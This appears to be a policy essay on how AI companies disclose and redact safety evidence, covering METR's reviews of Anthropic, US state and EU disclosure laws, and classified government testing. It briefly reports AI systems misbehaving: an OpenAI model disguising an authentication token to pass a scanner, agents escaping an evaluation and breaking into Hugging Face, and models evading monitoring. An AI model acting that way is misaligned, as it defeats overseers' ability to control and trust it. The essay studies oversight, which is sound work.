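Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compared this with the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

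The difference matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safety commitments to its models' abilities, sets a threshold at a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. A reader of the public sentence would conclude that Anthropic had not reached the threshold, and would have no reason to think it was close.

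Anthropic's estimate of 1.97 was close enough to two that the true figure could plausibly be above it. If we assume, for illustration, that the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, the probability that the true figure exceeds two is 46 per cent. Anthropic suspected that its estimate was too high, but even if the best estimate were 1.85, the probability would be 31 per cent.

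The public sentence accurately stated Anthropic's central estimate but left out the company's doubt. No reader could have detected this omission from the sentence itself. To catch such cases, an evaluator has to compare the wording of the two versions as well as read the passages the company removed.

By November outsiders could infer more. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version, concluded from the public text that Anthropic had already crossed it. The public index helped make this possible. Mowshowitz noted that the estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR included recent internal models. Even a few additional data points can therefore be useful to readers who never see the rest.

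### What one favourable review is worth

Readers who cannot see the evidence can still learn something from an evaluator's verdict, but how much depends on how the verdict reached them. Every number in the following example is invented.

A reader starts with a belief of 0.8 that a control is adequate. An evaluator approves adequate controls 90 per cent of the time and inadequate ones 30 per cent of the time. The company commissions one review, and it is favourable. By Bayes' rule, the reader's belief should rise to

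(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.72 / 0.78 = 0.92

Now suppose that the company could commission three independent reviews and show the public only a favourable one. An adequate control would receive at least one favourable review with probability 1 − 0.1³, or 0.999. But an inadequate control would have a good chance too, with probability 1 − 0.7³, or 0.657. A reader who knows that the company could do this should raise their belief only to

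(0.8 × 0.999) / (0.8 × 0.999 + 0.2 × 0.657) = 0.7992 / 0.9306 = 0.86

The published review could be worded identically in both cases, but in the second it is worth about half as much to the reader. With ten reviews to choose from, it would be worth almost nothing, because nearly every control would get at least one approval.

The table shows how much the reader's belief would change if the company disclosed all the results.

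| What the reader knows | Belief that the control is adequate |
|---|---|
| No review took place | 0.80 |
| The company commissioned one review, and it was favourable | 0.92 |
| The company may have chosen one favourable review out of three | 0.86 |
| All three reviews were favourable | 0.99 |
| Two of the three were favourable | 0.84 |
| One of the three was favourable | 0.20 |

The 0.86 is an average of the three possible results below it in the table. One of them should alarm the reader, but the company can make it look the same as the others.

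If the company commissions only one review and publishes it, a favourable verdict still raises the reader's belief to 0.92, even if the company could have vetoed publication. The veto affects what readers should infer when nothing is published. A reader who knows that the review took place, and that the company would have published a favourable verdict, should lower their belief to 0.08 / 0.22, or 0.36. A reader who thinks there was only an even chance that any review took place should lower it only to 0.72.

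A veto is much less useful to a company if the public knows that a review is under way. In March 2026 Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report, but it let METR say publicly throughout the process that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared.

The example also assumes the reader knows how strict the evaluator is. If the evaluator approves 60 per cent of inadequate controls rather than 30, a single favourable review raises the reader's belief only to 0.86, the same as when the company can choose among three reviews by a stricter evaluator. A reader who sees verdicts without evidence has no good way to tell a strict evaluator from a lenient one. The reviews may not be independent either. Three evaluators who read the same selection of documents could easily make the same mistake, and then three approvals would be only slightly stronger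 evidence than one.

### What to disclose about an engagement

A company should first disclose how many reviews it commissioned on a question, including any it blocked or abandoned, preferably by announcing each review when it begins. This reveals nothing about how a control works. A reader who has one favourable review and no information about others should assume that the company may have selected it.

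Readers also need to know when the scope of an assessment changes. Bot Mutiny reported that, partway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between improving capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on it, so there was no finding for Anthropic to redact. Readers know about the check only because METR disclosed that Anthropic had dropped it.

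Readers also need to know which version of a report the evaluator judged. Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report after seeing METR's draft review, and METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its review. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and recommended the earlier review because it assessed the report as METR first received it. The later review is a better guide to whether the final argument holds, but the earlier one better shows how well Anthropic reasons before an outsider corrects it. This matters because no outsider reads many of Anthropic's internal documents.

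Evaluators should disclose what rights the company had to veto or redact, whether it used them, and whether any finding depended on what it removed. METR already publishes a short statement of this kind. In its report on four companies, for example, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the text noted it. METR itself judged what was important. The statement would be more useful if METR always included whether the hidden evidence made it more or less worried, as Jurkovic and colleagues did for Anthropic's monitoring. An evaluator can nearly always disclose this without helping an attacker.

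Personal ties belong in the same statement. METR disclosed that one member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Including the same items in every review would reduce this pressure a little, because the evaluator would not have to decide each time whether to raise the subject.

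### The case for evidence transparency

These disclosures help readers decide how much to trust a verdict, but they don't let readers check it. Cotra wants evaluators to aim for evidence transparency, publishing as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Outside scientists would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but Cotra argues that they should be able to read the report and form their own views on hard scientific questions, without having to trust the evaluator's judgement.

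She expects three benefits. First, companies would learn enough about each other's safety methods to try them. Competitors find it hard to share such details privately, for social and legal reasons, so they learn about each other mostly from public information. Second, scientists outside the industry could help set safety standards. They would share the harm if people lost control of AI, but they have much less to gain from going faster than company employees do, so they would probably balance safety and speed differently. Third, outsiders could evaluate the evaluators, which would make it harder for companies to get away with choosing friendly ones. In the example above, this would help a reader find out whether an evaluator approves 30 per cent of inadequate controls or 60.

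Cotra accepts that full transparency is not achievable, because evaluators have limited time and companies will insist on some redactions. METR's report on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in has an appendix on methods but omits the prompts and code METR used. Cotra still thinks any careful reader of the report can interpret the findings about as well as she can.

### The case for trusted summaries

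Anthropic argues that security and commercial secrecy prevent it from publishing everything relevant to its safety work. Its alternative is to give evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. This can work well. An evaluator limited to publishable evidence might never have seen the examples that changed METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. A company that expected everything to be published would also have a reason to show evaluators less or write less down.

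Readers have to trust whoever writes the summary. If Gyges is right that METR is not meaningfully independent of Anthropic, a verdict from METR without supporting evidence is worth much less. Published evidence would lose less value because readers could assess it themselves, though they would still have to worry about what METR had left out.

The case for publication is stronger for control systems than for research speed, except where the evidence reveals a weakness that the company has not yet fixed. The first benefit Cotra describes is that companies can learn from one another. This would be partly harmful if Anthropic published a detailed account of how it speeds up its research, because competitors might use it to do the same. But it is usually good for everyone if a rival copies a better monitor.

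Much of the evidence about controls is harmless to disclose. METR's March review disclosed that Anthropic monitored only 10 per cent of its use of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and recommended raising this to nearly 100 per cent. If the company chooses the monitored sessions at random, the figure is of little use to a misbehaving model. Readers who had assumed that Anthropic checked everything learn a lot from it. The 4 per cent of training environments that the scan missed is a similar case.

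A summary of evidence that has to stay hidden is better than nothing if readers know the terms on which the evaluator wrote it. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions in the November assessment but accepted them as a condition of getting it at all. He thinks Congress should subpoena Anthropic to see the full version.

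## What the law requires companies to disclose and lets them withhold

Anthropic and METR agreed by contract what METR could see and what Anthropic could delete. Legislators have started to set minimum disclosure rules for some of the same information. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's follows in January 2027. The European Union could not enforce its rules for the most capable models until August 2026. Each law requires companies to disclose some safety information to the public and some only to an authority, but the laws differ considerably in which information goes to whom.

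### Two earlier proposals

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed "differential disclosure". A company would describe its training runs, including the model's architecture, data and computing power, only to government. It would share risk assessments, incident reports and explanations of safeguards with government, independent experts and other developers, but developers would receive them only if they contributed their own. Kolt and colleagues conceded that these categories overlap, since a new technique for controlling a model may also reveal how the company trains it. They also warned that requiring companies to report test results could discourage thorough testing.

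Anthropic's 2025 *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* called for companies to publish a safety framework and a summary of tests for each new model. They could redact trade secrets, confidential business information, and anything that would materially compromise public safety or the model's security, as long as they briefly identified and justified each redaction. The proposal had no confidential channel to a regulator. It also gave companies 30 days to correct a violation.

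California's law, signed in September 2025, resembles Anthropic's proposal but is stricter in some ways. It has no 30-day grace period or general exception for confidential business information, and it adds confidential reports to the state. Neither California nor New York adopted the idea of sharing safeguards in confidence with experts and rival developers, who are probably better than a state office at spotting technical mistakes.

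### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) imposes most of its duties on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework (§22757.12(a)). The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including safeguards, outside evaluators, the security of model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. With each new model, the company must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of any outside evaluation (§22757.12(c)).

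California's Office of Emergency Services receives information that the public does not. Large developers must send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months (§22757.12(d)). Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police (§22757.13(c)).

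Most of SB 53's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or an actual catastrophe. Anthropic ran its contractor platforms without biological-weapons filters for eleven months, the last four after SB 53 took effect. This probably would not have qualified, because Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse. The only category that requires no harm covers a model that, outside a test designed to provoke this behaviour, deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. An OpenAI model that disguised an authentication token to get it past a scanner might fit, but the company makes the first judgement about how much the risk has increased.

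SB 53 lets a company redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law (§22757.12(f)). The company must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted original for five years. These requirements roughly cover two of METR's four criteria, scope and justification, but not materiality. A company could apparently comply by writing "two paragraphs removed, cybersecurity", and readers would not know whether those paragraphs supported or undermined its conclusion. SB 53 also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This ban might cover an especially selective redaction, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith (§22757.12(e)).

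SB 53 doesn't require any official to approve a redaction or read the original, so it lacks the check that METR provided on Anthropic's risk reports. The requirement that companies keep the unredacted information for five years mainly helps someone who investigates later.

Martinez, a legal commentator, points out that the right to redact applies only to documents that a company publishes. A developer therefore can't rely on it when reporting to the state, even if the report includes a business partner's confidential information. This may cause little difficulty in practice, because SB 53 calls for summaries and for "a short and plain statement" of an incident, which let the company leave out many details.

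Employees can also report what a company withholds. California protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they have reasonable cause to tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk (Labor Code §1107.1). A company cannot use a confidentiality agreement to stop them. An engineer who knew that a redaction hid a broken control could therefore tell the attorney general, but this protection doesn't cover telling the press.

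### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that legislators would pass later. She signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original text with one much closer to California's law. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is now Article 44-B of the state's General Business Law and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

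New York's law has the same grounds for redaction, duty to explain it and five-year rule as California's SB 53 (§1421(5)). But New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while California requires only a description of its approach. New York also gives companies 72 hours to report an incident (§1422(3)), compared with 15 days in California.

The larger difference is that New York is creating an office that may consider additional reporting or publication requirements (§1429), while California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power under SB 53. The New York office will be part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Large developers will pay the office's costs in proportional shares (§1428), much as banks pay for their supervision. The fees cover administration of the act, which does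 not require the office to test models, but the office's income will not depend on the goodwill of the companies it supervises.

### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU relies more on private filings with regulators. Article 53 of its AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk, meaning risk on a large scale, to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

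According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for employees of AI companies, these duties apply to any company that has trained a model with at least 10²⁵ operations and deployed it in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver. California's threshold is ten times higher. A company can show that it complies by following the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, so it has to show compliance another way and may receive more requests for information.

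Signatories give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework (Measure 1.4). They also submit a report on each new model by the time they put it on the market, and may redact it only where national security law requires (Measure 7.7). The public gets summaries of these documents only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk (Measure 10.2). A company may remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries, along with anything that would make its safeguards less effective if published. The Code does not require it to mark or explain these removals, so the public may not know that anything is missing, though the AI Office can compare the two versions. Companies must also publish a summary of the content they used to train their models (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026), but this reveals little about controls.

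The Code allows companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Of the three regimes, only the Code commits companies to bring in outside evaluators, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act only require companies to describe how they use them. The Code says evaluators should have adequate access, information and time, and recommends at least twenty business days. Their access might include a version of the model with few safeguards. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one.

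| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments for each new model (§22757.12(a), (c)) | The same, with a detailed framework (§1421(1), (3)) | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary for systemic risk (Measure 10.2) |
| What only the authority gets | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports (§§22757.12(d), 22757.13(c)) | The same (§1422(2), (3)) | Full framework and model reports; incident reports; technical documentation on request (Measures 1.4, 7.7; Commitment 9; Article 53) |
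| Grounds for redacting public documents | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws (§22757.12(f)) | The same (§1421(5)) | Effectiveness of safeguards; sensitive commercial information (Measure 10.2) |
| Duty to explain redactions | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy permits | The same | None |
| Originals | Company keeps them for five years | The same | AI Office has a full copy |
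| Who may demand more | Attorney general, using investigative powers outside SB 53 | The new office, by making rules (§1429) | AI Office, by requesting information or evaluating the model (Articles 91, 92) |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation (§22757.15) | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation (§1427) | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) |

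### The EU's powers and their use so far

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), it can now request documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Commission can evaluate models before release and restrict their access to the European market.

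Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts and require access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can use these powers when the information it has requested is insufficient to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. METR has never had a legal right to such access. A company that refuses access or supplies misleading information can be fined a percentage of its turnover. For a company with yearly turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum fine would be 600 million euros, or 3%.

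In return, Article 78 requires officials to maintain confidentiality, protecting trade secrets, source code and security interests. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must store it securely and delete it once they no longer need it. EU staff remain bound by professional secrecy after they leave their jobs. These rules make it easier to give the AI Office sensitive details, but they generally prevent an official who finds a weak control from describing it to the public.

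The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining the power to do so. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents companies that receive such requests, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative until then, but now expected companies to have their documentation ready. Companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. It does not appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92 or a fine.

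Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, wants the office to be more active. He reportedly complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. That happened in July, when the Code already called for incident reports but the Commission could not yet punish a company for failing to send one.

### Following one filter threshold

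This example of these rules in practice uses invented numbers. A misuse filter scores each request from 0 to 100 and blocks any that score above 70. The service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. The filter misses 5 of these and wrongly blocks 1,000 harmless requests. After users complain, the company raises the threshold to 80, and the filter then blocks only 200 harmless requests but misses 15 dangerous ones. An evaluator would want to know the threshold, both error rates and the date of the change.

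California would probably learn none of this. SB 53 requires companies to describe their "thresholds", but these are the levels of ability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, not the settings of a filter. A framework can lawfully state that the company filters dangerous requests without giving further detail. If the number 70 was never in the framework, the company does not have to redact it, explain the redaction or keep an unredacted copy. Changing the threshold to 80 would not alter the framework either, so the duty to publish and justify material modifications within 30 days would not apply. The quarterly summaries concern internal use, so they would not normally cover a filter on a public product.

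If the company did include the threshold in a document, it could try to redact it on cybersecurity or public safety grounds. The law permits only necessary redactions, so that claim would be weak if users could estimate the threshold by sending test requests. The company would have a much stronger case for redacting a list of the 15 dangerous requests that got through.

Because New York requires detail, the company might have to disclose more about how it sets and changes its filter, though probably not the number itself. The new office could make a rule requiring companies to file their filters' error rates and report any significant change, but no such rule exists yet.

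In the EU, the model report must cover safeguards, and the AI Office receives it in full. If the report omits the threshold, the office can request it under Article 91, along with the error rates and a history of changes. It could also use Article 92 to send its own test requests through the filter. Of the three regimes, only the EU's clearly lets an authority check the company's answer itself. The public would still see only a general description of the filter and could not tell whether the company had removed the number.

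### Public-records requests

Public-records laws let anyone request documents that officials hold, which could expose sensitive information that a company files with a government. California and New York exempt specified documents from these laws. California exempts incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use, and reports from protected employees (§22757.13(f)). Officials do not have to show that releasing a particular report would cause harm. The legislature's stated reason for the exemption was that such reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

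California will publish anonymised yearly totals of the incidents it has reviewed starting in 2027, and New York will do the same starting in 2028. So few companies are large enough for these laws to cover that readers may be able to guess which ones were involved, and officials may respond by making the totals less informative.

The New York exemption seems to contain a drafting error. It covers assessments of risk from internal use "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one" (§1422(6)), but the duty to file them is in section 1422. The corresponding reference in California's law is correct, so New York's legislators may have copied the structure without updating the reference. A court would probably read the exemption as they intended. More importantly, the exemption does not mention filings that the new office might require by rule. If the office asked for filter error rates, a company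 would have to rely on general exceptions, such as the one for trade secrets, unless the information was part of an exempt report.

A state exemption also does not bind the federal government. California may send incident reports to federal agencies, and the federal Freedom of Information Act would govern requests to those agencies for the reports. That act exempts confidential commercial information, so much of the material would probably stay secret, but federal officials would decide what to release.

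The EU has no blanket exemption of this kind. Under Regulation 1049/2001, the Commission must refuse to release a document if release would undermine public security. It must also refuse if release would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A journalist can therefore more easily argue that the public should see evidence of a failing safeguard, although the Commission decides first and court challenges are slow.

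Lawsuits can also make information public. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI had recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The public could not have learned that figure from the incident reports, even if OpenAI had filed one for every case.

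### California's attempts to learn more

Before filing the lawsuit, California investigated OpenAI using powers outside SB 53. The California Attorney General's Office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that Attorney General Rob Bonta had served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September. According to the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders. In the complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

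These are one side's allegations, and OpenAI may have had legal grounds for its redactions. SB 53 would not provide those grounds, because its right to redact covers only published documents. If the allegations are accurate, a state with subpoena power had received less information about these incidents than METR and Redwood Research needed for their reports on the break-in. OpenAI cooperated with METR, but the attorney general was investigating the company for possible violations, which gives any company a reason to disclose as little as it can.

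Bonta announced the suit in his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, separately accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI committed to assess every new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to give it a tier from one to three for each. The company then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

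OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It had published assessments under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, but according to the Midas Project that framework does not assess loss of control. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI assigned the tiers privately. If it did, SB 53 would seem to require it to publish a summary of the results and explain any redactions; if it did not, it seems to have departed from its own framework. No court has decided whether OpenAI complied.

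The possible penalty is small in either case. Three violations would cost at most 3 million dollars. If a court counted each missing tier separately, three releases with four missing tiers each would be twelve violations, which would cost at most 12 million dollars. Under New York's scale, twelve violations would cost up to 34 million dollars.

### Promises too vague to check

The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had promised something specific, and most companies promise less. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve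 on every criterion would have scored 51 per cent, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with known methods.

The frameworks were especially weak in areas that matter to an outside evaluator. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Several companies measured their risks relative to competitors, which could allow standards to fall across the industry. For loss of control, companies typically described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would use.

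Stelling and colleagues graded companies' written frameworks, not their conduct, so a company with a poor document may have good controls, and one with a good document may have poor controls. The scoring also involved judgement, and the benchmark came from much older industries. The study appeared in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, and the companies may have improved their frameworks since then. But its findings about wording are still directly relevant to SB 53, which makes a company's framework the standard for judging its conduct.

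Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. A company that promises it "may consider" a pause keeps that promise whether it pauses or not. In the misuse filter example above, a regulator with complete access to the logs could establish that the company raised its threshold from 70 to 80 and that the number of missed requests tripled. But if the company had promised only "appropriate" filtering, the regulator would have no agreed limit to compare this with. If the company had promised to catch at least 90 per cent of dangerous requests in a specified test, the same logs would help to show whether it had broken that promise, because the filter's detection rate fell from 95 to 85 per cent.

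More access does little to enforce a vague promise. SB 53 may even encourage vagueness, because it penalizes a company for breaking its own framework but sets no minimum level of safety for the framework to meet. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove numbers from the framework. New York's requirement for detail might counteract this, depending on how strictly the state's new office interprets it.

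The EU is in a better position because Article 55 itself requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever they promise in their frameworks. The AI Office could conclude that a filter was inadequate even if the company had never committed to a detection rate. But the Code of Practice also relies on words such as "adequate" and "appropriate", so the office would have to defend its own interpretation, possibly in court.

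There are decent reasons to give companies some discretion. They do not know which safeguards will work on models they have yet to build, and a fixed threshold can become obsolete or encourage them to train for one test. A company could keep this discretion while promising to record each significant change to a safeguard, the reason for it and its measured effect. A regulator could check that the company kept this promise without having set a threshold in advance.

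### Proposals that are not yet law

No federal statute imposes comparable duties nationwide, though Executive Order 14409 concerns the government's own classified testing. Three proposals before Congress would go further than the state laws. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December 2026, and none would displace stricter state rules.

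Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards, so evaluators could still face vague promises. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. An applicant that withheld evidence would risk a delay, whereas under SB 53 the state has to discover a violation and sue. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Their access would be similar to METR's at Anthropic, but companies could not make them leave. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

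ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from an American advocacy group, separates two tasks often combined in these debates: checking whether a company follows its framework (compliance assurance) and judging whether the framework is good enough (adequacy assurance). ARI would eventually let accredited private firms share the first task but would always leave the second to government. It would also require companies to file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their own research, and to report material changes within four business days. The public would get an annual summary. These reports would give officials regular access to the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment, but the public would not see any more of it.

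Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies that make them, so a company can decline a test or limit what the institute sees without breaking the law. A House of Commons committee addressed this lack of statutory powers of access in *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689), published in November 2026. Select committees can only make recommendations, to which the government normally replies within two months. New powers would need an act of Parliament.

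## Classified testing by governments

The US government, like Britain's AI Security Institute, tests frontier models only with the developer's agreement. Since the summer of 2026, part of the American process has also been classified, so only people with a security clearance may know how it works. A classified test may produce no public verdict, unlike METR's reviews of risk reports, which give readers a verdict even if some of the evidence is missing.

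### The executive order, step by step

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented it as a way to strengthen cyber defences, protect critical infrastructure and keep the country ahead in AI. The order's section on testing, section 3 of the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers.

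The benchmark measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", meaning its ability to attack or defend computer systems. It does not measure whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether the developer's filters, monitors or halt mechanisms work.

Officials also set a threshold on the benchmark, and a model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Because the threshold is secret, developers cannot tell from their own tests whether a model has crossed it. They have to ask the government, as the law firm Latham & Watkins pointed out in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*.

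A developer with a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days. The government must accept conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and use. The 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", rather than to the public. Thirty days is about 21 working days, close to the 20 that the EU's Code of Practice recommends for outside evaluators, but the order sets no minimum.

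The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order does not define "trusted partners", but says that early access should promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A separate passage names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might need such models to defend themselves. The order does not say how long the partners have the model before everyone else.

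### How voluntary the process is

Section 3(c) states that the section does not authorise a compulsory licence for AI models. Just Security, an online forum on law and security, argued that the president could not have created one without a statute anyway, and that the courts would have stopped him if he had tried.

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a directive of 12 June led Anthropic to suspend worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within ninety minutes. At first, Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 only to an undisclosed group of trusted partners. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on 26 June, and said that the government had asked it to limit the release.

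The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the result "voluntary" in name only, though the Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. These events took place before officials had finished the framework, so they don't show how it works in practice. But any developer now deciding whether to take part knows how quickly the Commerce Department can take a model off the market. The law firm Ropes & Gray had warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the voluntary steps could become expectations.

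### Whether governments test control systems

A capability test measures how much harm a model could do if nothing stopped it, while a control test measures whether its safeguards would stop it. The NSA's threshold is based on capability, so a highly capable model would cross it even with excellent safeguards, and a less capable model would not, even with none. Designation therefore does not show whether a control works.

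Officials could also use their 30 days of access to test safeguards. The order neither requires nor forbids this. The framework might settle the question, but the government has not published it. Protect Democracy complained that independent evaluators cannot know whether the review tests for the kind of failure that let OpenAI's models escape an evaluation and break into Hugging Face in July.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under separate agreements with developers. According to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI have given CAISI models to test before release since 2024, and other leading developers joined in 2026. Tech Jack Solutions notes that these agreements do not depend on the executive order.

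CAISI has tested some control systems under its agreements. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that CAISI and the British institute had examined successive versions of its misuse filters before release. OpenAI reported the same month that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI said it fixed within one business day. Both accounts concern safeguards on customer products, and neither describes a government test of the monitors and containment around a company's own unreleased models, where the failures of July and September 2026 occurred.

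### What Britain's institute sees and publishes

The UK's AI Security Institute has had unusually good access to misuse safeguards. According to Anthropic's 2025 account, government testers received prototypes of the filters, versions of the model with and without protection, and documents on the filters' design and known weaknesses. During testing, they could also see the scores the filters gave to requests. OpenAI said it gave the institute non-public details of its safeguards against biological misuse, and that the institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

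With this access, testers can learn whether a filter failed and why. The company gets the details and can make repairs, but the public gets much less. In a December 2025 report on trends, the institute wrote that it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. For two models released six months apart, its experts needed about 10 minutes to defeat the biological safeguards of one and more than seven hours to defeat those of the other.

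The institute did not name the two models. Readers learned that safeguards can improve roughly fortyfold in half a year by this measure, but a hospital or university could not use the result to choose between products, and no one could check whether the company with the weaker safeguards had since improved them. Naming the companies would have embarrassed one of them and might have directed attackers to it if its safeguards were still weak. It might also have made companies less willing to volunteer for tests, and the institute cannot compel them to take part.

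### The case for secrecy

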